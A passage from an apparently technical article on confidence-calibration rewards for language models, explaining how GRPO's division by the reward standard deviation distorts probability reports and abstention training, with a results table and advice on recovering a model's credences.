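CREDO's target mixes the reply's own result with the average result for the question, so it isn't exactly the chance that the reply is correct. With equal weights and groups of eight, the ideal output is a weighted average, with 56% of the weight on the reply's chance of being correct and 44% on the model's success rate for the question. If a reply has a 0.9 chance of being correct and the model gets the question right half the time, the ideal output is 0.725. The mixing reduces noise in training, but it pulls the confidence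 towards the average for the question.

### How GRPO's division spoils a good reward

A reward that favours reporting the true probability can still lead a model to report extreme ones if the training algorithm rescales the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* shows this with models that answer with a probability and are rewarded with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Bereket and Leskovec compared standard GRPO, GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, RLOO, and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm that uses a second model to predict the expected reward.

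They first used the simulated categories described above, and then trained Qwen3-4B on real laboratory data to predict whether switching off a gene in a cell would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. The figures for the gene data come from genes the model hadn't seen in training.

| Algorithm | ECE, simulated categories | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
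|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

In the simulated categories, GRPO drove every report to the lowest available number when the true frequency was below ½ and to the highest when it was above ½. A simplified calculation explains why. Suppose the outcome is "yes" with probability p and all the model's reports are close to c. A slightly higher report gains in proportion to 1/c if the outcome is "yes" and loses in proportion to 1/(1 − c) if it is "no". The average pull is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero when c equals p.

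All the reports in a group share the same outcome, so the standard deviation of their rewards is proportional to 1/c in a "yes" group and to 1/(1 − c) in a "no" group. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels both factors and leaves a pull of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This no longer depends on c, so if p is above ½, the reports rise until they reach the limit.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. In large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards trains the model toward probabilities proportional to each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the reward when that outcome occurs. They trained a model to forecast real events with and without the division. The division worsened the probability scores, mostly by harming calibration, but did not significantly change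 how often the top-ranked outcome occurred.

The same problem arises in RLCR when the sampled answers to a question are all right or all wrong. Luo and colleagues and Tan and colleagues left the division out of their RLCR runs. Fan and colleagues describe GRPO with the division, which might be one reason their RLCR model improved less in mathematics.

Dividing by the standard deviation also explains an earlier failure to train models to abstain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) puts a target t between 0 and 1 in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns 0. An answer with a chance p of being correct then has an expected reward of (p − t)/(1 − t), which is better than abstaining only if p is above t. But if a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removes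 the effect of their size. Under GRPO, the model abstained equally often whatever the target was.

He and colleagues removed the division and also shrank the rewards for high targets, which would otherwise dominate training. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Varying the target gives another way to measure a credence, because if the model answers a question at a target of 0.6 but abstains at 0.7, its choices imply a credence between the two. The method is still imprecise. If the model had answered at the 0.9 target only when its chance of being right exceeded 0.9, its accuracy there would have been above 90%, not about 81%.

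### When inversion is still worth trying

A confidence reward is the better choice for a developer who is about to train a model. It avoids most of the measurements the inversion requires, and its results are easy to check against labelled questions. The main precautions are to leave out the division by the standard deviation and to measure ranking as well as ECE.

These methods change the model, though, so they don't reveal what credences an existing model had. Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Luo and colleagues needed about 60 hours on four high-end processors for each run with a 7-billion-parameter model. Inverting an existing model is worth trying if both policies and the training rule are available and the answers are short enough to read their probabilities directly.

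Inversion also recovers credences for the answers that the model didn't give. A stated confidence of 0.6 in one of three answers doesn't show how the remaining 0.4 is divided between the other two. That division could matter to a doctor choosing which alternative diagnosis to test for next.

A developer can use the two methods to check each other in a single training run. Under RLCR, an answer with a chance p of being correct has an expected reward of p² if the model reports its confidence accurately. With two possible answers, the difference in expected reward is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1. This is the same as under a correctness-only reward, so the two-answer inverse still applies, provided that the penalty on the confidence report is about the same for both answers. The developer could train with RLCR and a known policy-first penalty, then compare the model's stated confidence with the credence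 recovered from its answer probabilities. If they disagreed, the developer could use labelled questions to check which was closer to the truth.
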